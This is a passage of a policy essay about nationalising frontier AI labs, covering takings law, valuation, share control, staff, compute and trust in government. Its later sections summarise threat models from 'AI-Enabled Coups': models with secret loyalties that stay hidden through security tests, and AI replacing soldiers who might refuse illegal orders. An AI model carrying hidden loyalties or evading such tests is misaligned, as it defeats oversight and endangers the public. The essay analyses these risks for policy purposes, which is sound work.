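Even a friendly purchase would need Congress, because only Congress can appropriate the money. Under a 1945 law, a federal agency also needs specific statutory authorisation to set up or acquire a corporation to act for it. The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, point out that it did so without clear government-wide legal authority. Companies that agree to such a deal have little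 reason to challenge it in court, but a lab being taken over against its will would have strong reason to do so.

### The draft laws that mention nationalisation

Senator Blackburn's draft bill does not appear to supply the missing authority. It refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", but *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a hostile review from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports only that the draft directs the Department of Energy to study nationalisation.

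The same words appear in an earlier bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. That bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model until they complied. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill would also have the programme draw up options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

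Under the bill, officials would therefore only suggest ideas, and nobody would gain the power to take over a company. Officials would consider nationalisation because superintelligence was coming, regardless of who had lobbied for what. The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" does include a significant erosion of economic competition, so the testers would collect some evidence about it. But they would be looking for harm that AI systems do to markets, and a lab can exclude its rivals by lobbying Congress even if its models do no such harm.

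A law that took over a lab because it had lobbied would invite constitutional objections that the two bills avoid. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish named people or companies without a trial, and the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes lobbying. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected TikTok's claim that a law forcing its sale punished it without a trial, because the judges accepted that Congress was protecting national security. A nationalisation law would be safer if it, too, had a protective purpose. That purpose would be easier to show if the trigger were a rule's effect on competitors than if nationalisation were used as a deterrent, since a deterrent works by making owners worse off.

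### Public use and just compensation

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property only for public use and with just compensation. Public use is the easier condition to meet because the Supreme Court reads it broadly. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the Court upheld a law that forced some large landowners to sell to their tenants. A few families and estates owned almost half of Hawaii's land, and the state wanted to break up what it regarded as an oligopoly. The Court accepted this as a public use, so Congress could probably take a lab to undo a captured market.

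The government would owe compensation even if it took a lab's weights and training methods without touching its shares, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Calling the transfer a tax might not remove that obligation. Huddleston and DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, cite their colleague Ilya Somin's view that Senator Sanders's 50 percent tax, payable in stock, would be an obvious confiscation. Somin's conclusion is not certain, because courts usually give Congress a lot of freedom over taxes. But a one-off tax on a handful of companies, payable only in voting shares, looks more like a taking than most taxes do.

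The closest modern case is that of the insurer AIG. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion and demanded almost 80 percent of the company in return. Starr International, AIG's largest shareholder, sued for compensation. In 2015 the trial judge in *Starr v. United States* ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares. But he awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding of illegality, ruling that any such claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders.

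The appeal did not settle whether officials who rescue a company can demand ownership of it. The trial judge's reasoning about damages is no longer binding, but it follows the usual rule that compensation depends on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. This rule helps Schneier and Sanders's plan to nationalise labs that have failed. It helps much less with a lab that has won protection from its competitors, because such a lab would be valuable and its owners would lose a great deal.

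Anthropic, at least, does not look close to failing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus the company published on 26 October, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion in hand. The headline loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes when the company's stock rose.

### The price

Anthropic planned to list on the Nasdaq before the end of 2026, according to *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (Revell, 2026). In the summer its chief financial officer declined to commit to a valuation, according to *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO* (Wiredesk, 2026), and OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027. The table therefore uses the latest private valuations, $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. A stock-market valuation could easily be a few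 hundred billion dollars higher or lower. For comparison, the federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the shares | $965 billion | $852 billion | $1,817 billion |
| As a share of a year's federal spending | 14% | 12% | 26% |
| 50.1 percent of the shares | $483 billion | $427 billion | $910 billion |
| As a share of a year's federal spending | 7% | 6% | 13% |

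Buying both labs outright would cost about as much as the federal deficit for 2025, so the government would have to borrow roughly twice as much as usual that year. It could do this, because it would receive two valuable companies in exchange and could pay the owners in bonds. At 4.5 percent, interest on the debt for Anthropic alone would be $43 billion a year. The company's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was about $8 billion at an annual rate, so the purchase would pay for itself only if the business kept growing very fast. A public owner that cut prices or gave the models away would take even longer to recover the money.

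The state would also take on the company's commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is more than 12 years of revenue at the August rate of $65 billion a year. The $800 billion shouldn't simply be added to the purchase price, because the commitments fall due over many years and the lab would use what it paid for. But a government that bought Anthropic to slow down AI would inherit orders for enough computers to accelerate it.

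A separate question is whether the government must pay for the value that the restriction itself adds to a lab, which was $150 billion in the earlier example of a rent of $10 billion a year. The government has a respectable legal argument for refusing. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), a ranch was worth more because its owners held permits to graze cattle on federal land nearby. When the government took part of the ranch, the Supreme Court ruled that it did not have to pay for the value its own permits had created. A lab's gain from a restriction is also value that the government created. But the labs' lawyers would have grounds to contest the comparison, because the permits were revocable and applied to the government's own land, and the justices warned against taking the principle to its logical conclusion.

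Congress could try to avoid the argument by paying what the lab was worth before the restriction passed. This works only if investors did not see the restriction coming. Suppose a lab would be worth $900 billion without the restriction and $1,050 billion with it. If investors think the restriction has a 40 percent chance of passing, they will value the lab at $960 billion before the vote. Paying that price would still give the owners $60 billion for a restriction they should not have won.

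Valuing a lab at an earlier date would exclude more of the rent, but also more of the value it has gained for other reasons. OpenAI first called for licensing in May 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at a few billion dollars. That would not be just compensation for the company that exists now. A court would have to estimate what the lab would be worth in a market without the restriction, and the owners' and government's experts would probably disagree by more than most federal programmes cost.

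### Control of Anthropic and OpenAI

The majority stakes in the table would not give the government control of either lab, though they look cheap. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public. Anthropic's trust keeps its power to elect most of the board. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that vote only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Wiredesk puts Amodei's holding at about 2 percent of the firm, so the founders' power depends little on how much of the company they own.

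A government that spent $483 billion on ordinary shares would therefore receive half the profits but, as with a minority stake, could still lose every important vote. It would have much the same problem at OpenAI, where the nonprofit foundation appoints the board.

A law could instead take the founders' share and the trust's right to choose directors. If compensation depends on what the owner lost, this might be fairly cheap, since the trust has no financial stake and the founders' single share pays almost no dividends. The founders would argue that they should also be paid for control of a company worth $965 billion, as buyers pay for control in ordinary takeovers. Investors who kept their shares would also sue if the government ran the company at their expense, arguing that it had in effect taken the value of those shares. If the government ran the company for profit to avoid such suits,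 the investors would keep receiving any excess profits from regulatory capture.

Mowshowitz thinks that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. So who the state would be taking control from depends on when it acts. Congress could settle all this in a statute, but an order to buy a majority of the shares would not settle it.

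### Researchers who can leave

An AI lab depends on people who can find another job within days, whereas a steel mill works much the same under a new owner provided the workers turn up. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, stresses in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that much of a lab's knowledge is unwritten. Researchers choose training settings partly by judgement, and results that look miraculous often have no clear explanation. The government could seize the code and weights but not that judgement. It also could not stop employees from resigning, and California does not enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor.

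In jhallard's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals for the military. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four important people leave within a month. Senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, go first because they have strong convictions and can afford to give up their shares. Reorganisations follow, then financial trouble and a government bailout, and the state ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier. jhallard says the story is invented, and it assumes one misfortune after another. But its prediction that alignment researchers would leave first is worrying for a takeover meant to make AI safer.

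Some evidence suggests that staff can block a change of control. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The employees were defending a popular chief executive, and a sale of their shares was also at stake. A takeover that kept the managers and paid for the shares might meet less resistance.

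Ordinary federal rules cap most salaries at around $200,000, while jhallard mentions packages of tens of millions of dollars for researchers Meta hired from rivals. Paying researchers civil-service salaries, as Schneier and Sanders want, would probably drive most of them out of a lab that was still succeeding, though it might work at a failed lab whose staff had fewer offers. A public corporation can pay more. The Tennessee Valley Authority has paid its chief executive around $10 million a year, which suggests that Congress will tolerate high pay when the money comes from customers.

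But money might not be enough. Meta spent heavily on star researchers but, in jhallard's judgement early in 2026, had still not caught up with the leading labs. Many core researchers are already rich and care more about the mission than about pay. Some hold visas or second passports and might not get security clearances, so a lab that moved into classified work could lose people who wanted to stay.

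This obstacle may shrink. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research, and jhallard expects power to move from researchers to a small group of executives as that succeeds. A lab that depends on 15 executives would be much easier to take over than one that depends on 200 researchers. The government could wait for this to happen, but its reason for nationalising the lab may not allow a delay. A restriction that excludes competitors does more damage each year, and safety advocates most fear a lab that can improve its models almost without people.

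### Computers that belong to someone else

A government that bought a lab would acquire few data centres. Anthropic trains and runs its models largely on chips in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and other companies, which is why its prospectus lists large leases. A state-owned Anthropic would therefore rent some of its computers from a private competitor.

The government is better placed on computing than on most of the other preconditions. If the leases survived the change of owner, the state lab could go on paying rent. If a cloud company tried to get out of them, the government could use Title I of the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. The president would have to find that computing was scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. That finding would not be difficult,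 since AI companies are signing leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But giving the state lab priority would delay everybody else, and competitors would rightly call this another restriction in the incumbent's favour.

Cloud companies would keep some power after a takeover. The Cairo Review describes them as possible "quasi-regulators" after Amazon reportedly alerted officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A company that hosts a model can see things about its use that an owner who doesn't run the machines cannot, and it can switch those machines off. A government that wanted full control of a lab's models might also want the data centres.

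Google DeepMind is the hardest lab to take over, because it has no shares of its own. The government could buy all of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for several trillion dollars, but it would then also own a search engine, an email service and YouTube. Or Congress could order Alphabet to separate the lab. Lawyers would then have to divide the staff, chips, data and software that the lab shares with Google's other products, and value a business that has never had a market price. A takeover that left out DeepMind would keep one of the three best-known labs in private hands, with two weakened competitors.

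### Keeping the models secret

Safety justifies a takeover only while the state can keep the dangerous models under its control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copied it could use it without paying any of the hundreds of billions of dollars the public spent on the takeover, and could also remove its safeguards.

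*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats security for model weights and for algorithmic secrets as separate problems. The distinction matters during a takeover because guards and encryption can protect the weights, but researchers carry the algorithmic secrets in their heads, and some of them would leave. The paper rates the risk of misuse under a US national project as low, because a central project can limit how far dangerous capabilities spread. That rating holds only if the security works. The paper rates the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high. It prefers an international halt, so it has no reason to understate the risks of a national project.

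Selling public access to a state lab's models would also create a security risk, because Chinese developers could use distillation on them too. The government could stop most of this by restricting who may use the models, but it would then be denying most of the public access to a lab it had taken from shareholders in the public's name. No lab, public or private, is known to have served everyone while preventing all leaks.

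### The developers left outside

After buying OpenAI and Anthropic, the government would still face Google, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the Chinese labs and everyone who can download an open-weight model. The restriction that prompted the takeover would also still be in force, and the government would have to keep, extend or drop it. Each choice weakens part of the case for taking over the labs.

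If the state kept the restriction unchanged, newcomers would remain shut out, and any established lab it had not bought would go on earning protected profits. This might be acceptable for a year or two while officials learned what the labs knew. A permanent restriction would leave roughly the same problem that critics of capture had complained about, except that the state would own part of the market.

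Extending the restriction makes more sense if the danger is real, because careful testing at a state lab does not protect anyone from a private lab's poorly tested models. The government would need to absorb or limit the remaining American labs, stop the publication of dangerous weights and reach an agreement with China. Downloaded models are already on computers all over the world, so a ban would mainly affect future ones. These measures would exclude more competitors than any rule the labs are known to have asked for. Only strong evidence of danger could justify that, and much of the evidence would come from the government's own lab.

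The state could also drop the restriction, let anyone compete and run the labs as a public option. Consumers would benefit, but repealing the restriction without buying the labs would have saved $1.8 trillion. The government would also own labs that were losing value, partly because it had just removed their protection, and their researchers could now join or start competitors.

Time is a constraint on all three choices. If open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, a takeover that stopped progress at the state's labs for six months would erase their lead over models that anyone can use for free. The Cairo Review adds that every expansion of Washington's discretion over American labs makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who want a reliable supplier. A takeover would be a very large expansion of that discretion. Nationalising two or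 three labs therefore achieves little for safety unless the government can also do something about the other labs, and it had no plan for that at the end of 2026.

### Who decides that capture has occurred

Other arguments for nationalisation depend on events that are fairly easy to recognise, such as a lab going bankrupt or a model causing a disaster. Regulatory capture is a matter of judgement, and neither the labs nor their rivals, who would gain from a finding against them, can judge it impartially. The government has a conflict of interest too, because it passed the restriction and would receive the lab. A president who wanted control of a lab for other reasons could easily use capture as a pretext.

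The proposal therefore requires a body independent of both, and the United States does not have one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has technical staff, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls on Anthropic. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, works for Congress. The Federal Trade Commission studies competition, but President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025, so its members have little protection from the White House. Federal judges are independent, but they decide whether a law is valid, and a law shaped by regulatory capture usually is.

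Nobody has clear authority to decide whether even one model is dangerous. The Cairo Review concludes that when officials and Anthropic disagreed in June about whether Fable 5 was safe to release, agencies, cloud providers and the White House improvised a decision together. It will be harder still to decide whether a rule about all models goes further than the danger requires.

Congress could create a commission for the purpose. Its members might serve long fixed terms, and courts, states and scientific academies might nominate some of them. None could own shares in an AI company or have recently worked for one. The commission would need the power to demand lobbying records and unpublished test results, and enough engineers to repeat the tests. It could apply the five-part test. If the trigger depended only on the rule's effect, it could leave out who asked for the rule and whose influence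 passed it.

The commission should not make the final decision on a takeover, because only Congress can authorise and fund one. Congress faced a similar problem with military bases. It could never agree which to close, since every base had a local defender, so from 1988 it let an independent commission draw up a list that legislators could reject only as a whole. An AI commission could likewise send Congress a finding that required a vote within, say, 90 days. Legislators could still ignore the finding or change the procedure, but they would have to do so in public.

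The standard of proof would strongly affect how many of the commission's findings were wrong. Suppose that labs and their allies win 100 restrictions, of which 20 are captured. If the commission judges each one correctly 80 percent of the time, it will identify 16 of the captured rules but also condemn 16 of the 80 sound ones. Half of its findings would be wrong, and each could lead to the seizure of a company. If it still identified 16 captured rules but condemned only 1 percent of the sound ones, about 95 percent of its findings would be right. Few expert bodies are that reliable on questions where experts disagree. This is a reason to make repeal the normal response to a finding, and to require a second, separate finding that repeal would be dangerous before Congress considers buying anything.

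## Why the proposal depends on a trustworthy government

A common objection to nationalisation is that it helps only under a trustworthy government. A commission could find that labs had captured a rule, and Congress could buy the labs, but neither could choose who governs the country afterwards. Whether the objection is right depends largely on how much more damage a bad government could do with a lab it owned than with a private lab on its territory.

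### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's belief that a government will act well, and trustworthiness is whether it can and will. A government often has one without the other. *Trustworthy Government* (Levi, 2022) treats COVID vaccination in the United States as a case in which the federal government deserved trust but part of the public withheld it. In one survey Levi cites, 18 percent of respondents were unvaccinated and resistant. People can also trust a government that does not deserve it, which Levi compares to falling for a con.

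The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks public debate focuses on trust when it should focus on trustworthiness. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she told a parliamentary audience that the aim should be more trustworthiness. She also doubts that polls measure much, because people tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants and then get cross when their operations are delayed. Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill* reports that she therefore suspects the much-discussed loss of trust may exist mainly in survey answers. In the surveys that Levi reproduces, only 20 to 25 percent of Americans now trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time. That figure would make it harder to win public support for a takeover, but it is poor evidence of how well the government would run a lab.

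The political theorist Russell Hardin (2002) argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* that I have reason to trust you when your own interests include taking mine seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. A shopkeeper who depends on regular customers has that kind of reason not to cheat them. *Finding Trust in Government* quotes Hardin's conclusion that trust in government was "conceptually and epistemologically impossible for most citizens". Möllering (2013) replied in *Trust without knowledge?* that this was overstated.

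Congress does not need to settle that dispute before it buys a lab. As Levi argues, citizens should rely on institutions that make officials act in the public's interest rather than on faith in the officials. But Hardin's account raises the concern that if a government takes its citizens seriously partly because it needs them, it may do so less when advanced AI can replace them.

### Four things to look for

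Norris's *Trust in Government Redux* divides trustworthiness into competency, impartiality and integrity, while Levi looks at services, fair procedures, administrative capacity and leaders' motives. For the owner of an AI lab, the qualities that matter most are competence, public purpose, restraint by other institutions, and durability when the government changes. These would matter, for example, if a state-owned lab had just trained a model that could find serious flaws in almost any software.

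**Competence** means that officials understand what the model can do, keep it secure, and warn hospitals and power companies about the flaws it finds before criminals find them too. Honest officials who misread the test results might release the model too early, or withhold it while the flaws remain unfixed. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, report that both the United States and the European Union struggle to fill critical AI posts, and expect that building the necessary capacity will take years. A takeover would bring in the lab's own experts, if they stayed, but someone in government would still need to know enough to supervise them.

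A government with **public purpose** warns everyone who uses the flawed programs, while one without it might warn its donors first and use the remaining flaws to read the opposition's email. Competent officials can then do more harm because they understand the model well.

A government has **restraint** if others can check a president who orders the lab to search journalists' phones. A court should be able to forbid the search, the legislature should be able to cut off funding, and an employee should be able to tell the press. Secrecy weakens all of these checks, since a judge cannot stop an operation that nobody outside the lab has heard of. Extra paperwork is no substitute for them. O'Neill gives the example of accountability rules that distract midwives from their work by making them tick boxes.

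The durability of legal limits on the lab matters because the next president inherits the model and the list of unrepaired flaws. If only an executive order forbids the lab from spying on Americans, a new president can revoke it on the first day. A statute would last longer, but only as long as courts enforced it.

Levi writes that a government's trustworthiness is seldom complete and varies between agencies. The United States, for example, scores well on some measures of the rule of law but ranks low among its peers on criminal justice. A science agency might therefore be fit to test models for biological risks even if a security agency should not be allowed to run an AI lab.

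### The objection in steps

In its strongest form, the objection runs as follows:

1. Nationalisation moves control of the lab to whoever controls the state.
2. The state also has the police, the army and the courts.
3. Advanced AI makes rulers less dependent on other people's cooperation.
4. Under a bad government, public ownership can therefore be worse than private capture.

The executive would have the most direct control over the lab if it became a government agency. A public corporation has a board that separates the lab from the president, but that separation may not last. Directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority serve fixed terms, yet in 2025 President Trump dismissed enough of them to leave the board without a quorum.

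A state that owned an AI lab would escape some limits that a private owner faces, because it has other powers. Sam Altman can overcharge customers and lobby Congress, but he cannot arrest a critic or postpone an election. If a government owned OpenAI, it could combine the company's models with tax records, intelligence files and the power to prosecute. Courts and legislators would still have authority over that government, but they would depend on its officials to enforce their decisions against it.

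The argument depends most on its most speculative claim, that AI could reduce a government's need for people's cooperation. If that claim is wrong, a bad government that owned an AI lab would be unpleasant but, like one that owned a telephone company, would still rely on thousands of people who might refuse to help.

### How AI could replace the people rulers need

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators got in anyway and voted to lift martial law within three hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems trained to obey the president might have carried out the same orders fully.

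*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove that protection. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them, so nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. People who run an AI project could give its models secret loyalties that would stay hidden during security tests and take effect once the armed forces relied on the models. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning until no one could stop them.

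Public ownership would make it easier for a government to obtain AI models that are openly loyal to its leaders. A private supplier can build limits into the models it sells to the army, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon, while a state lab would have to follow its owner's orders. Secret loyalties are also a danger in private labs, where a chief executive could order them, and state ownership might reduce that danger if independent inspectors got better access. A state is more likely than a company to keep the best models for its own use, because a company loses sales by withholding a model, while a government can justify doing so on national security grounds.

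The argument is a forecast about AI that could replace most of the people a ruler relies on, and it assumes that governments would put such AI in charge of weapons and ministries. Armed forces might refuse to give AI that control, or might buy from several suppliers so that no single lab could control all their systems. The risk therefore depends on how governments use AI as well as on who owns the labs.

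Citizens could also lose influence without a coup. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives the public some bargaining power. A state that drew much of its income from its own AI lab would need wage earners less. In Hardin's terms, fewer of the state's own interests would include the interests of wage earners.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an earlier paper by two of the same three authors, compares several competing projects with a single one that would do all the West's most advanced AI development. A government that nationalised the leading labs and kept newcomers out would come close to creating a single project, although a state could own two labs and keep them separate.

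With a single project, Western labs would no longer have to neglect safety to keep up with each other, and the government would have fewer security systems to defend against thieves. Forethought thinks both benefits may be smaller than they look. Regulation could also slow the race, and competition gives labs a reason to examine one another's products and publish safety research. A single project would be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more tempting target.

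Nationalisation could lengthen or shorten America's lead over China. Pooling American chips might extend that lead, which would leave more time to slow down later, when the models became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and a larger bureaucracy could cancel out the gain.

A single project would concentrate power. Few outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Companies would no longer compete to sell advanced AI to everyone else, so the rest of the world would probably get weaker models, and get them later. The project would also grow closer to the government, because the president's limited attention would go to one lab instead of being split among several.

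The project's design could make it depend somewhat less on a trustworthy government. It could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought replies that a company in a competitive market has to serve its customers to survive, whereas these limits would depend on policy, so a government could abandon them more easily. Forethought has not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

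The paper's best guess, held with a great deal of uncertainty, is that centralisation is "probably net bad". This rests partly on its estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe. Someone who put the figure at 50 percent might reasonably accept more political risk in return for less racing to build AI.

The essay also supports private labs less strongly than its best guess suggests. Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects, and that running either well depends on the US government doing its job. A government that cannot be relied on to run one lab might also fail to regulate several private ones.

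### Favouritism without a coup

Ordinary politicians could misuse a nationalised lab without seizing power. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, argued against public ownership partly on these grounds. He warned that companies would court officials for protection and contracts. He also cited reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned companies suffer from politically motivated interference and can become "conduits for political finance, patronage" and private enrichment. The US government has already used its golden share in US Steel to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

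Thierer's best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines, and it approved none. In 1971 the economist Alfred Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's service gradually comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies, because it relies on them to provide the service. President Carter put Kahn in charge of the board later that decade. Kahn decided that the only solution was to abolish it, and he helped persuade Congress to do so.

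The airlines were private, so their example is at least as much an argument against strict regulation as against public ownership. But Kahn's reasoning probably applies more strongly when the government owns the company. Officials who ran a state lab would have their careers and budgets tied to it, and could cite safety to deny a competitor permission to release a better model. That would recreate the capture that had led to the takeover, with the state's lab as the protected company. However, elected politicians did end the airlines' protection after about forty years.

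Thierer also worries about speech, since people increasingly learn about the world, including their government, from AI models. He quotes a warning from Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organisation, that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". His example of present-day pressure is the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. This shows that a government can intimidate companies it does not own. But a private broadcaster can refuse and go to court, which would be much harder for the managers of a state lab.

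This suspicion of the state is older than socialism. Hardin (2002), in *Liberal distrust*, traces liberalism to hostility towards governments that enriched some people by restricting the opportunities of others, which is very close to the modern complaint about regulatory capture. The early liberals' remedy was to reduce the state's power over commerce, which nationalising an AI lab would increase.

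### How likely a good government has to be

*The practice of trust* quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trustworthiness. When we call someone trustworthy, we imply that the probability that they will act well is high enough for us to cooperate with them. How high it must be depends on what we stand to lose.

Suppose public ownership of a lab is worth +10 under a good government and −30 under a bad one, while private capture is worth −5 whoever governs. If *p* is the chance of a good government, public ownership is worth on average

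10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30

This is better than −5 only if *p* is above 0.625. A government only slightly more likely to be good than bad would not meet that threshold.

In these illustrative numbers, public ownership beats private capture by 15 under a good government and is worse by 25 under a bad one. The threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the two, which is 25/40, or 0.625. If a bad government could use the lab to set up a permanent dictatorship, so that public ownership under it was valued at −300 instead of −30, the threshold would rise to about 0.95. People who take AI-enabled coups seriously therefore have good reason to demand much more of a public owner than people who mainly expect waste and favouritism.

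The trigger for nationalisation also tells us something about *p*. The government takes over a lab only after granting a captured restriction, and bad governments probably grant more of those. Suppose *p* is 0.7 to begin with, and that a good government gives in to such lobbying 20 percent of the time and a bad one 60 percent. Once the restriction has passed, the chance that the government is good falls to

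(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44

So the event that is supposed to justify the takeover would also push *p* from above the threshold to well below it.

### A bad state can use private labs too

The main reply is that the example makes private labs unrealistically safe from a bad government. Officials can use the Defense Production Act to make labs fill the army's orders first, impose export controls, or threaten a lab's contracts. If private labs are worth −20 under a bad government and still −5 under a good one, leaving them private is worth 15*p* − 20 on average. Public ownership is then better if *p* is above 0.4.

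This reply is stronger the less private ownership protects against a bad government. If such a government could use private labs as freely as its own, public and private ownership would both be worth −30 under it, and public ownership would be the better choice at any *p* above zero.

Private ownership seems to give some protection against the government. When Truman seized the steel mills, the companies sued and won within eight weeks. They could sue because they had their own lawyers and shareholders with money at stake. After a nationalisation, those shareholders would be gone, and the lab's managers would answer to the government they needed to sue. Employees could leak or resign under either kind of owner, so ownership makes less difference to those checks.

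The protection that private ownership offers against government abuse depends on the courts. While judges are independent and officials obey them, a company's lawsuit can delay an abuse long enough for others to notice. If officials ignore the judges, a private lab can do little except shut down its own models, and soldiers could prevent that.

### When the government changes

All of this treats the government as a single gamble, but a public lab would probably outlast the government that created it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of a good government in each of four presidential terms, and that each term is independent of the others. The chance that all four are good is

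0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

If one bad term could do permanent damage, the relevant figure is 41 percent, which is far below the 62.5 percent threshold and barely above the 40 percent one. Sixteen years is also not long for a public institution.

The case for public ownership would be much stronger if the damage done by a bad government ended with its term. Each term would then be a separate gamble with *p* at 0.8, and public ownership would be worth +2 on average. Private capture would be worth −5 or −8, depending on whether a bad government could use private labs. Whether later governments can undo the harm therefore matters more than small differences in *p*.

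Treating each government's chance of being good as independent of the last is a strong assumption, since governments inherit courts and habits from their predecessors. If the first government had an 80 percent chance of being good, and each good government gave the next a 95 percent chance, the chance of four good governments in a row would be 69 percent. A bad government can likewise make the next one more likely to be bad by filling the courts with its supporters.

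### Regulators, owners and voters

Defenders of public ownership point out that regulation also requires a trustworthy government. A corrupt regulator can sell exemptions, and an incompetent one can approve a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock add that even plans to let private bodies oversee AI need a capable government office to supervise those bodies.

Regulation gives a bad government less power to abuse than nationalisation does. Winter and Bullock accept that the risk of abuse should seriously limit the powers governments receive over AI, so they do not recommend broader emergency powers. They think some kinds of capacity carry little of this risk, such as expertise in testing models, which helps an agency protect citizens without making it much better at threatening them. An agency that trains and operates the models could threaten citizens as well as protect them.

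Regulation is also a harder alternative for nationalisation to beat. A trustworthy government could probably end the capture without buying the labs, by repealing the rule or replacing it with a fair one. Suppose this reform is worth +6 under a good government and leaves the labs as exposed as before under a bad one. The table compares public ownership, still worth +10 or −30, with each alternative.

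| Alternative | Worth under a good government | Worth under a bad government | Public ownership is better if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private capture, out of a bad state's reach | −5 | −5 | 0.625 |
| Private capture, partly within its reach | −5 | −20 | 0.40 |
| Repeal or fair regulation | +6 | −20 | 0.71 |

The last threshold is the highest because a good government gains only 4 by owning the labs instead of regulating them, while a bad one still does 10 more damage as an owner than as a regulator. This comparison favours nationalisation only where regulation would achieve much less than +6, for example where the danger is too poorly understood to write rules about.

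Another reply is that voters cannot dismiss the people who run private labs, such as Altman or Amodei, and that a chief executive could plant secret loyalties as easily as a general could. If private capture carried a 5 percent chance that a lab's owners would seize power, an outcome worth −100, the average value of private capture would fall from −5 to about −10, and the threshold in the original example would fall from 0.625 to about 0.51. This is a serious objection to treating private ownership as the safe choice. Still, a chief executive trying to seize power would have to overcome rival labs and the government, including an army that a president would already command.

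Elections can remove a bad government, whereas there is no guarantee that a market will remove a bad monopolist. Elections are the main reason to hope that the damage from one term would be temporary. But voters choose a president for many reasons, and few would know enough about a secretive lab to hold its managers to account. A president could also use the lab to study voters, write propaganda and watch opponents. The more willing a president is to abuse the lab, the less dependable elections become, so courts, legislators and journalists must be able to stop such a president between elections.

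Most government failings don't rule out a benefit from nationalisation, so it is too strong to say that nationalisation helps only if the government is trustworthy. A government that hired a few cronies and ran the lab inefficiently might still make public ownership worth −3, which is better than −5. But nationalisation helps less if the government lacks competence or public purpose, and it may help too little to be worthwhile.

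Nationalising a frontier lab makes sense only if courts, a legislature or the press can stop the government from abusing it, at least once AI can replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an order. Without those checks, a government with a frontier lab would be more dangerous than a private monopolist, even if it was competent and had promised to serve the public. A government can hire competent staff after nationalising a lab, but independent courts have to exist beforehand and remain independent under later governments.

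## What earlier state ownership shows

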